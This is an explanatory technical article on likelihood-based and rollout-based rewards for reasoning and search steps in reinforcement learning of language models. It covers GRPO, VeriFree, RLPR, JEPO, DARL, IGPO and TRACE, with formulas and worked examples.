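# Likelihood-based and rollout-based rewards for intermediate reasoning and retrieval steps in language model training

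## Why intermediate steps need a reward of their own

In training, likelihood-based and rollout-based rewards score the intermediate steps a language model takes as it reasons or searches before answering. A likelihood-based reward measures how probable the known correct answer is after a step, while a rollout-based reward measures how often the model reaches that answer when it continues from the step several times. Developers add these rewards to a check of the final answer because that check cannot show which steps helped.

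### Training on questions with known answers

Each training example pairs a question *q* with a reference answer *a\**, the known correct answer, which the training code uses but the model normally does not see. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy, written π) makes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A full attempt, from question to final answer, is called a rollout.

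A search agent, a language model that can send queries to a search engine, might use three searches to answer the question "Which river runs through the town where Hermann Hesse was born?", whose reference answer is "Nagold". The first search finds the birthplace, Calw, the second finds the river that runs through Calw, and the third confirms the river on another page. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes rollouts like this, in which every turn but the last contains reasoning, a query and the retrieved text, and the last contains the answer. In a mathematics problem, the steps are parts of a derivation and the model doesn't need to retrieve anything, but the training problem is the same.

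An outcome reward is computed only from the final answer. For mathematics, it is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For search, Wang and colleagues use a graded version based on the word overlap between the given answer and the reference answer, with a penalty for output in an invalid format. In both cases, the reward is zero at every position before the end, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally defines it.

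The most common way to turn outcome rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect at each token (a word or piece of a word). GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts with each other. It samples a group of *G* rollouts for the same question, collects their rewards *r*₁, …, *r*_G, and gives every token *t* of rollout *i* the same advantage:

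$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model, and a KL penalty discourages drift from a reference copy. For a search agent, the training code leaves retrieved text out of the update because the model did not write it.

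Suppose three of eight rollouts on the river question end in "Nagold". The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each token in the three correct rollouts gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each token in the five wrong ones about −0.77.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula is then undefined, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make the dependence exact. For right-or-wrong rewards with *k* correct rollouts out of *G*, and leaving aside clipping and the KL term, the update from one question is

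$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that would make the correct and the incorrect rollouts more likely. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It peaks when the group splits evenly and vanishes when the group is unanimous.

How often that happens depends on the model's success rate *p* on the question. A group of *G* independent rollouts is unanimous with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. At *G* = 8, this is less than 1% when *p* is 0.5 and about 66% when *p* is 0.05. Bay and Yearick estimate a unanimous share of 44% over the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, based on its recorded solve rates. The share varies by model and dataset, and changes as the model improves during training. Only the KL term contributes to the update on a unanimous group. *Mechanistically Interpreting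 the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this case with 190 problems that a small mathematics model had solved in either all or none of 512 rollouts, and finds that the KL penalty dominates the updates.

Larger groups help, but they require more sampling. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question with a 50% success rate needs 11 rollouts to realize 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, and a question with a 5% success rate needs 69. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* that sampling rollouts already takes up most of the resources used in GRPO training.

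*DAPO* (2025) offers a less demanding remedy. It samples more questions than needed, discards those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and fills the batch with questions that have mixed results. Training then reaches the same performance sooner. But the model still learns nothing from the discarded questions, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the hardest ones are the most likely to be discarded, which narrows training to questions of middling difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) derives another side effect. On a hard question, most wrong rollouts are in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. Filtering removes those zeros, so the average penalty on the remaining wrong rollouts grows, while the average bonus on the rare correct ones barely changes. As a result, training discourages the sampled errors more than it reinforces the correct answers.

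Silent groups do not explain every failure on hard questions. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which also uses groups of eight, hard questions contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, against 5.26 for easy ones. Yet none of the 156 questions in that analysis was silent throughout all five runs, and 35 of them improved slowly even though they contributed mixed groups at least as often as the average learnable question.

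### One advantage for every step

In one of the five failed rollouts on the river question, the first search finds Calw and the second finds the Nagold. The third, meant as confirmation, brings up a page about the Neckar, a larger river in the same region, and the model answers "Neckar". Every query in that rollout gets the advantage −0.77, including the two that found the right town and the right river. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) describes the same pattern in search agents, as well as the reverse, in which redundant searches in a successful rollout receive the full bonus. The credit-assignment problem is deciding which actions deserve credit for a result that arrives only at the end.

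An outcome reward can still teach a model which searches help, given enough rollouts. Searches that find Calw will turn up more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so their bonuses eventually outweigh their penalties. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the rollout leaves the expected update pointing towards a higher success rate, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets without reversing the direction. The penalty for a useful search in a failed rollout is therefore noise that more sampling averages out, and the case for step rewards depends on how much sampling that takes.

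Whether intermediate steps need their own reward depends heavily on rollout length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives typical reasoning rollouts of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents take from ten to over a hundred turns and routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Zhang judges a single advantage per rollout to be workable for reasoning, where few decisions are critical, but increasingly uninformative for agents. He estimates, using a rough scaling argument, that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about a hundred times worse in a hundred-turn task than in a single-turn one.

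GRPO can take step rewards. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant in which a process reward model, a separate model trained to score intermediate steps, scores each step. The variant normalizes these scores across all steps in the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. This leaves open where the scores should come from if nobody has labelled the steps.

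### Two ways to score a prefix

A rollout consists of steps τ₁, …, τ_T. The prefix $h_t=(q,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_t)$ is the question $q$ plus everything the model has written and retrieved through step *t*, and $h_0$ is the question alone. A score for a prefix should measure how close it has brought the model to the reference answer, and there are two ways to compute this score without human labels.

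The answer likelihood is the probability that a language model gives to the reference answer if it must answer immediately after the prefix. With the reference answer split into tokens $a^*_1,\dots,a^*_L$, Wang and colleagues compute it as

$$P_t=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\pi(a^*_j\mid h_t,a^*_{<j})\Big)$$

The code feeds the reference answer's tokens to a scoring model and records the probability the model assigns to each, a procedure called teacher forcing in which the model generates nothing. Dividing by *L* makes $P_t$ the geometric mean of the token probabilities rather than the probability of the whole answer, which would shrink as answers grow longer. The scoring model can be the policy in training, as in Wang and colleagues' work, or a frozen copy, as in Tao and colleagues' work, which uses the average log-probability.

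The step value is the probability that continuations sampled from the prefix end in a correct answer:

$$V_t=\Pr(\text{correct final answer}\mid h_t)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R^{(k)}$$

Here the model continues from $h_t$ to a final answer *K* times, and the checker marks each result $R^{(k)}$ as 1 or 0. The success rate *p* from the previous pages is $V_0$, the value of the question alone. Each estimate requires generating *K* more continuations, with live searches if the task needs them.

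The two scores can differ for the same prefix. Once the agent knows that Hesse was born in Calw, it may still be unable to name the river without another search, so $P_1$ stays low. One more search will probably find the answer, so $V_1$ is already high. The scores also behave differently on questions where GRPO provides no training signal. The answer likelihood $P_t$ is defined for every prefix even if no rollout succeeds, which is its main attraction for Wang and colleagues, though this does not guarantee that it is informative. On a very hard question, the sampled continuations may all fail as well, and then $V_t$ is zero for every prefix.

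### The score itself or its change

However the code scores a prefix, it can reward a step with either the score after the step or the change in score the step produced. Discussions often conflate this choice with the choice of scoring method. The figures below, invented for the river question, show how this choice affects the rewards.

| Prefix ends after | $P_t$ | Change in $P_t$ | $V_t$ | Change in $V_t$ |
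|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.05 | – | 0.40 | – |
| Search 1: birthplace | 0.15 | +0.10 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Search 2: river | 0.80 | +0.65 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Search 3: confirmation | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

If the reward for each search is the level of $P_t$, the confirming search gets the most, 0.85, although it added almost nothing. A fourth and fifth search that repeated it would also get 0.85 each. If the reward is instead the change in $P_t$, the search that found the river gets the most and a repeat gets nothing. The changes also add up to the last score minus the first, here 0.80, regardless of the number of steps, so an agent cannot raise that sum by adding redundant steps.

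Wang and colleagues call the change in answer likelihood the information gain of a step, and the term can also cover a change in step value. Other names are in use, such as Tao and colleagues' "temporal-difference credit". Information gain in this sense is a difference between scores, whereas Shannon's quantity is an expected reduction in uncertainty. It also doesn't necessarily measure what the step caused. Zhang warns against combining predictive value, information gain and causal contribution into one number called "credit".

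A reward for an intermediate step can be based on the likelihood of the answer or on sampled continuations, and it can score either the level after the step or the change from before it, which gives four kinds of reward. Wang and colleagues' method, IGPO, rewards each turn by the change in answer likelihood. Tao and colleagues also reward a change, but rescale the likelihood first. Zhang's survey describes two well-known methods that use sampled continuations. Math-Shepherd scores the level, labelling a step as good if a large enough share of its continuations reach the right answer. VinePPO scores the change, using continuations to estimate a token's advantage over the value of the prefix before it.

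| How the prefix is scored | Reward is the score itself | Reward is the change over the step |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | $P_t$: suited to a whole reasoning trace | $P_t-P_{t-1}$: IGPO |
| Sampled continuations | $V_t$: Math-Shepherd | $V_t-V_{t-1}$: VinePPO |

The reward in the top-left cell works poorly for single steps, for the reason the confirming search illustrates, but this objection doesn't apply to a whole reasoning trace. All rollouts in a group start from the same question, so they have the same $P_0$ if the scoring model is also the same. Subtracting $P_0$ from every reward shifts the group mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

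## Scoring a whole reasoning trace by the likelihood of the reference answer

A reasoning trace, written *z*, is everything the model writes between the question and its answer. To score a trace, the training code replaces the answer the model sampled with the reference answer and applies teacher forcing. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole reference answer:

$$p_z=\pi(a^*\mid q,z)=\prod_{j=1}^{L}\pi(a^*_j\mid q,z,a^*_{<j})$$

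Wang and colleagues' $P_t$ is the geometric mean of the same factors. Scoring takes a single pass through the model, which adds little to the compute needed to sample the trace.

This reward doesn't require a program to check whether an answer is correct, so it can extend training to subjects such as law or healthcare, which have reference answers but no reliable automatic checker. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called VeriFree for this purpose. Where the trace meets the answer, a tokenizer can merge characters from both into one token, which produces a token sequence that the model would not have sampled. VeriFree therefore ends the trace one character before the end of the tag that introduces the answer, where its tokenizer always has a boundary. Training became unstable when the trace ended after the full tag instead.

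### Why the probability can replace a correctness check

Suppose a sampled answer *a* earns 1 if it matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for a trace is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\}\big]=\sum_a \pi(a\mid q,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\}=\pi(a^*\mid q,z)=p_z$$

because every term of the sum is zero except the one for *a\**. Training on $p_z$ and training on exact match therefore maximize the same quantity. The equality also means that the answer likelihood and the step value coincide at the end of a trace, provided the checker demands an exact match and the likelihood is the full product. A continuation from that point consists only of the answer.

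What changes is the noise. If $p_z$ is 0.3, a sampled answer earns 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, a variance of 0.21 for one and the same trace, whereas computing $p_z$ gives 0.3 every time. Across traces, the variance of the exact-match reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\}\big)=\mathrm{Var}_z(p_z)+\mathbb{E}_z\big[p_z(1-p_z)\big]$$

The probability reward removes the variance that comes from sampling an answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate has no more variance than the usual one. Their estimate is the usual one averaged over every answer that could follow the trace, and averaging out a source of randomness cannot increase variance. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, prove a version that includes a leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other traces in the group.

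Lower variance helps on hard questions, where GRPO can get no signal because every answer in a group is wrong. If eight traces have $p_z$ between 0.02 and 0.10, all eight sampled answers will more often than not be wrong, but $p_z$ still ranks the traces.

The equality holds only when there is a single correct string. If the reference answer is "8/5" and a trace leads the model to write "1.6", a good checker accepts the answer while $p_z$ stays near zero. Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers would fix this exactly, but Tang and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding in general. Zhou and colleagues approximated this sum on mathematics questions by using a larger trained model to collect several correct forms of each answer. The extra forms improved results only slightly, so relying on one wording does little harm when answers are short and mathematical.

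In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 61,000 questions, all with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with a reward from a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model that judges whether two answers agree. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the judging model. At the two smaller sizes, the methods were within half a point of each other. In mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher with VeriFree than with the judging model on the AIME 2024 competition problems (25.2% against 17.8%), but lower on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems (30.5% against 39.0%).

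Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.82 between MMLU-Pro accuracy and average $p_z$ over training. Both tend to rise as training proceeds, so the correlation is weak evidence that $p_z$ is higher for the better of two traces for the same question.

### The two terms of the gradient

An ordinary correctness reward does not depend on the model's parameters once the model has written its response. A likelihood reward does, because the model in training also computes the score. Write $R(z)$ for the reward and differentiate its expected value with the product rule:

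$$\nabla\sum_z \pi(z\mid q)R(z)=\sum_z R(z)\nabla\pi(z\mid q)+\sum_z\pi(z\mid q)\nabla R(z)$$

Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, both sums are averages over sampled traces. For the log-probability reward, $R(z)=\log p_z$, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\underbrace{\log p_z\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid q)}_{\text{reinforcement of the trace}}+\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi(a^*\mid q,z)}_{\text{supervised training on }a^*}\big]$$

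The reinforcement term makes a trace more likely if it scores above the baseline. The supervised term is ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answer *a\**, with the sampled trace as context, so it raises the probability of *a\** whatever the trace says. If every trace in a group scores equally badly, the baseline cancels the reinforcement term but does not reduce the supervised term, so the model learns the answer without learning which reasoning leads to it.

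For the probability reward, $R(z)=p_z$, the same derivation multiplies both terms by $p_z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[p_z\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid q)+p_z\,\nabla\log\pi(a^*\mid q,z)\big]$$

Zhou and colleagues regard this weighting as an advantage. Their example is a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. A log-probability reward still trains the model to write "6" after that trace, which they suspect weakens the connection between reasoning and answer. With the probability reward, the supervised update almost disappears because $p_z$ is tiny for such a trace.

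Tang and colleagues' experiments support this concern for short answers. They varied the weight on the supervised term and found that values between 0 and 0.01 worked best on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. They suspect that larger weights led the model to memorize answers. On written proofs, however, a weight of about 1 worked best, and without the supervised term the likelihood of held-out proofs levelled off at a lower value. They attribute this difference to how much the trace settles in advance. A trace for a short-answer problem nearly determines the answer, while a trace before a proof is often an outline that leaves most of the proof to be written.

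The supervised term is optional. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) treats the score as a fixed number and uses it to reinforce the whole sampled response, including the model's own answer. The reference answer affects the reward, but the model never trains on it directly.

### Products, logarithms and averages

Yu and colleagues also change how the token probabilities are combined. A product is very sensitive to its smallest factor, so one token with a low probability, perhaps only because a synonym was more likely, can determine the score. They illustrate this with a three-token answer whose first token has probability 0.01 after one trace and 0.05 after another, while the other two tokens stay at 0.7 and 0.9. The table applies the common forms of the reward to their example, where $\pi_j$ is the probability of token *j*.

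| Reward | Formula | First token 0.01 | First token 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | $\prod_j \pi_j$ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Average probability (RLPR) | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_j \pi_j$ | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_j \log\pi_j$ | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_j \log\pi_j$ | −1.69 | −1.15 |

The product of the token probabilities grows fivefold, while their average grows by about 2%. However, the average no longer equals the probability of producing the answer. In a long answer, a single decisive error barely lowers the average if the model predicts the remaining tokens well.

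Yu and colleagues checked how well the average-probability reward separates correct responses from wrong ones. Human annotators judged eight responses to each of 100 questions, half from a mathematics dataset and half from a general one. The researchers then computed the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. On the general questions, the average-probability reward clearly beat both a rule-based checker (0.61) and a trained judging model (0.69). On the mathematics questions, the rule-based checker already scored 0.95. This is better evidence than VeriFree's correlation over training because it compares responses to the same question, though the sample is small.

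RLPR adds two steps. First, it subtracts the score the reference answer gets without reasoning and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Second, it drops questions whose rewards vary little within the group, much as DAPO drops groups that are all correct or all wrong. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B and training on 77,000 non-mathematical questions, the full method reached 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems. It reached 52.7% without the subtraction and clipping, and 52.5% without the filter. The subtraction alone leaves the advantages unchanged, so the first step's benefit presumably comes from the clipping, which gives zero to every trace that does not make the answer more likely than it is without reasoning.

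Replacing the average with the product lowered the TheoremQA score to 33.5%, by far the largest effect. However, RLPR does not limit the length of reference answers, and a product should do worst on longer ones. Yu and colleagues also reran VeriFree on the same base model and measured 47.6%. The two methods differ in more than the averaging, so the gap between their scores does not isolate its effect.

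JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, keeps the logarithm but moves it. The quantity they want to raise is $\log\mathbb{E}_z[p_z]$, the logarithm of the model's overall chance of producing the reference answer. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the log-probability reward maximizes only a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\log p_z]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\Big[\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{z_i}\Big]\;\le\;\log\mathbb{E}_z[p_z]$$

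The middle expression is JEPO's group bound, which tightens as the number of traces *n* grows. The advantage of a trace is the logarithm of the group's average probability minus the same logarithm computed without that trace. Four traces with invented probabilities show how the choice of reward changes the advantages, using a leave-one-out baseline throughout:

| $p_z$ of the trace | Advantage, probability | Advantage, log-probability | Advantage, JEPO |
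|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.36 | +3.69 | +1.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.04 | +1.84 | −0.07 |
| 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.23 | −0.27 |
| 0.001 | −0.17 | −4.30 | −0.29 |

The probability reward and JEPO hardly distinguish the last two traces, since neither trace contributes much to the chance of a correct answer. The log-probability reward penalizes the last trace more than three times as heavily as the second-to-last. It also gives the second trace a clear bonus, although a model that followed that trace would be wrong nine times in ten.

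The table also shows why plain probability fails on long answers. Multiplying all four probabilities by $10^{-100}$ leaves the advantages in the last two columns unchanged but makes those in the probability column practically zero. A 200-token proof, for example, has a probability near $10^{-112}$ if its average log-probability is −1.29 per token, which is about where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model begins on such data. The factor $p_z$ then makes the supervised term practically zero as well, so the model learns nothing.

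The log-probability of the reference answer can also be averaged by dividing it by the answer's length, *L*. For the simple log-probability reward, this only changes how much each question counts, because all traces for a question share the same reference answer. In JEPO's group bound, the division must come before the sum over traces, so it changes how the traces compare with one another. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO did not work well on proofs with this normalization.

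On MATH, JEPO matched reinforcement learning with a symbolic checker on held-out problems. A harder test used about 22,000 problems from the Numina collection, at least 40% of which had answers the checker could not handle. One variant used the checker's reward when at least one of the four sampled answers passed, and JEPO when none did and an outcome reward would give no learning signal. When the checker and a language model were used together for grading, both JEPO and this variant ended slightly above reinforcement learning with the checker alone. When only the checker was used for grading, JEPO improved more slowly than reinforcement learning with the checker, while the variant improved at about the same rate.

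### The wording of the reference answer

All these rewards favour one particular phrasing. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, object that models trained this way overfit to the reference wording, which does most harm in tasks such as writing, where many answers are acceptable. DARL starts from RLPR's average probability, here $r(a^*)$ for the reference answer and $r(a)$ for the answer the model sampled after the same trace. It adds a bonus when the sampled answer is somewhat less probable than the reference answer:

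$$\bar r=\alpha\,r(a^*)+\beta\,\Delta\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\Delta\le r(a^*)/\gamma\},\qquad \Delta=\max\big(r(a^*)-r(a),\,0\big)$$

The weights α and β add up to 1, and γ sets how far the two probabilities may differ. Huang and colleagues reason that if both answers are fairly probable under the model after the same trace, they probably mean the same thing. The training code does not check this, so a wrong answer within the permitted range also earns the bonus. Whenever the bonus applies, the formula reduces to $r(a^*)-\beta\,r(a)$, so the reward rises as the probability of the sampled answer falls.

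With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL raised the average over six reasoning benchmarks from RLPR's 50.0% to 51.3%. Most of that gain came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, where the score rose from 16.3% to 23.3%. The average over the other five rose by 0.2 points, and with Llama 3.1 8B the two methods' six-benchmark averages were almost identical. Huang and colleagues report a much larger average gain of 9.5 points on seven tests of logic, coding and writing, so the case for DARL depends mainly on those tests rather than on the reasoning benchmarks that RLPR used.

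### A comparison on short mathematical answers

The experiments behind the methods above used different models, data and update rules. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared the rewards under common conditions. They trained two instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, have short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof, a set of proofs, and Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, have long answers and about 50,000 examples each.

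For the short answers they sampled 32 traces per question and averaged the results over two training runs. Their binary baseline was not purely binary, since it paid 100 for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one in the right format. These are the results for Llama on MATH:

| | Before training | Binary | Probability | Average probability | Log-probability | Supervised, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
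| Greedy success (%) | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| Sampled success (%) | 10.8 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.7 | 10.0 |
| Perplexity | 67.3 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Greedy generation always picks the most likely next token, while sampled generation draws tokens according to their probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token of the reference answer, so lower is better and 1 would be perfect prediction.

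With greedy generation, all the rewards that train reasoning score within 1.5 points of each other. Kwiatkowski and colleagues state that every likelihood reward beats the binary one at this group size, but Qwen on DeepScaleR scored 37.9% with log-probability and 38.3% with the binary reward. With groups of four, log-probability scored about 1.5 points below the binary reward on MATH for both models. Log-probability's largest advantage was for Llama on DeepScaleR, 32.4% against 28.6%. Overall, the likelihood rewards match the binary reward on short answers without needing a checker, but they do not reliably beat it.

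The rewards differ more clearly under sampling, which lowers the log-probability model's score by almost 9 points and the probability model's by less than 3. The logarithm explains both the log-probability model's larger loss and its low perplexity. Lowering the reference answer's probability from 0.01 to almost zero hardly changes a probability reward but greatly reduces a log-probability reward. A model trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, which avoids confident errors but makes it sample wrong answers more often.

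This helps reconcile the earlier findings. Tang and colleagues always evaluated with sampling, and their simple log-probability reward did worse on MATH than JEPO or the checker. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute that result to the sampling. With greedy generation, they found no strong difference between JEPO and plain log-probability, and they judged JEPO's extra complexity unnecessary in their setting. Their results also bear on the apples example. If full-strength supervised training after faulty traces seriously damaged reasoning, the log-probability model should have had clearly lower greedy accuracy than the probability model. On MATH, the difference was 0.9 points for Llama and negligible for Qwen.

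### Proofs and the disappearance of reasoning

The probability reward failed on the long answers, as expected from the arithmetic. Llama's perplexity on reference proofs was 3.62 both before and after training with it. The log-probability reward and JEPO both lowered perplexity to 3.04, and the average-probability reward lowered it to 3.05. Supervised fine-tuning with no reasoning also reached 3.04.

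Trace lengths explain why these results are so close. Before training, Llama's traces before a proof averaged 474 tokens. After training with log-probability they averaged 9, including formatting tokens. With JEPO they averaged 34, and with the ineffective probability reward they averaged 470. Qwen's traces shrank from 226 tokens to 5 under log-probability. The models had almost stopped reasoning, so nearly all of the training effect came from the supervised term. On the mathematics datasets, the log-probability rewards also shortened the traces early in training, but they later recovered their length.

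Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause in the untrained models. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions and correlated trace length with the log-probability of the reference answer. For both MATH and proofs, longer traces for the same question tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability. Pooling all the proof traces gave a slightly positive correlation, but a group baseline compares only traces for the same question, so the within-question correlation is the one that affects training. When they used probability instead of log-probability on MATH, the within-question correlation was slightly positive, which is consistent with traces not getting shorter under that reward.

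They also found that the starting model gave the reference proof a higher probability directly after the question than after a trace of its own, so the trace had negative information gain. Shortening the trace therefore increased the reward. Training with a log-likelihood reward will remove reasoning wherever it makes the reference text harder to predict.

Three attempts to prevent the collapse kept the traces longer but did not improve predictions. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty on short traces both preserved length, but the reference proofs became less likely. The third attempt was a warm start. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on reference proofs placed after traces it had generated, to get it used to writing a proof after reasoning. Traces then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens. The warm start removed much of the harm caused by including a trace,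 but perplexity only matched supervised fine-tuning, so the traces still gave no measurable benefit.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Long traces may improve more slowly because it is harder to identify which of their many tokens helped. This would explain the recovery on mathematics, but not why the probability reward never shortens traces there. Alternatively, writing a long answer may give the model enough room to do the necessary computation internally, making a separate trace redundant. They suggest testing this with datasets whose answers range from short to long.

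Tang and colleagues got a different result on proofs. With Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, JEPO gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes over the data, and the likelihood also levelled off at a higher value. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this training ran about ten times as long as theirs, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each update used 128 questions instead of 8. Tang and colleagues also used larger models, so several differences could explain the disagreement.

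Even the positive result does not show that the reasoning improved. JEPO samples four traces for every proof, which takes more computation than a supervised pass over the same data. Its supervised term also trains on each proof after several different traces, and Tang and colleagues note that this adds variety. That variety could reduce overfitting even if the traces were useless. Both groups measured only the likelihood of the reference proofs, not whether the proofs their trained models wrote were correct.

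## Rewarding each step for the change in answer likelihood

A likelihood reward for a whole trace gives all its steps the same credit, but each search can instead be rewarded for how much it changes the likelihood of the answer. In the failed river rollout that ended in "Neckar", the searches that found Calw and the Nagold would probably earn positive rewards, and the search that returned the wrong river would probably earn a negative one.

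### IGPO's reward for a search

After a search, the prefix ends with retrieved text, and the model would normally continue reasoning rather than answer. IGPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, therefore appends a fixed template before measuring the answer likelihood. The template is a short completed thought, "Now there's enough information to answer", followed by the reference answer inside the tags that the model uses for its own answers. Teacher forcing on this text gives the answer likelihood $P_t$, whose logarithm $\ell_t=\log P_t$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

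The reward for turn *t* is $P_t-P_{t-1}$, where $P_0$ is measured on the question alone. The template includes a statement that there is enough information, even after a useless search. This statement appears at every prefix, so much of its effect should cancel in the subtraction. The last turn, in which the model answers, receives the outcome reward instead.

The code then blocks gradients through the reward, so the optimizer treats it as a constant. Without the block, a reward computed by the policy would add a supervised term to the update, as it does for whole traces. For a difference of log-probabilities, that term is $\nabla\ell_t-\nabla\ell_{t-1}$. It would raise the probability of the reference answer after the search and lower it before, so the model could increase its reward by becoming worse at answering without searching.

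Measuring every prefix separately would take one pass through the model per turn. Attention computation grows with the square of the text's length, so for *T* turns of equal length the passes would take about $1^2+2^2+\dots+T^2\approx T^3/3$ units of computation, against $T^2$ for a single pass over the whole rollout. Wang and colleagues use a single pass by placing one copy of the answer per turn at the end of the rollout and masking attention so that each copy attends only to the text up to its own turn. For ten turns this is about three times faster.

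The first version of the paper, from October 2025, defines the reward as the difference between probabilities. The March 2026 conference version still describes it that way, but for numerical stability it computes $\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}$, the change in average log-probability. This substitution can also change which search gets the highest reward.

### How much a given gain is worth

Suppose another rollout on the river question makes slower progress. The first search finds Calw, the second returns a page that lists the Nagold among several rivers of the region, and the third returns a page on Calw that names its river. In this example, the answer likelihood is 0.05 before any search and then rises to 0.06, 0.40 and 0.85. The third search receives the largest reward if rewards are changes in probability, which are 0.01, 0.34 and 0.45. With changes in log-probability, the rewards are 0.18, 1.90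 and 0.75, and the second search receives the most because it multiplied the likelihood by almost seven, while the third roughly doubled it.

Tao and colleagues argue that raw log-probability changes are misleading in their own way, since the same gain matters more when the answer is nearly settled than when it is far off. Their method, TRACE, measures the remaining gap $d_t=-\ell_t+\epsilon$, which is close to zero when the reference answer is almost certain. The small positive number ε is an offset. The score of a prefix is the log ratio of the initial gap to the remaining one, and a tool call earns the change in that score:

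$$U_t=\log\frac{d_0}{d_t},\qquad \delta_t=U_t-U_{t-1}=\log\frac{d_{t-1}}{d_t}$$

With ε at zero, a search that reduces the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns log 2, about 0.69. A search that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns about 0.02, although the log-probability rises by 0.1 in both cases. IGPO's original formula also favors the first search, by an even larger ratio, because that search raises the likelihood from 0.82 to 0.90, while the second raises it from 0.0061 to 0.0067.

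The table applies each formula to the slower river rollout. It assumes that the policy and TRACE's frozen scoring model give the same likelihoods.

| | Likelihood afterwards | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | TRACE, ε = 0 | TRACE, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1: town | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Search 2: list of rivers | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.90 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
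| Search 3: page on Calw | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1.35 |
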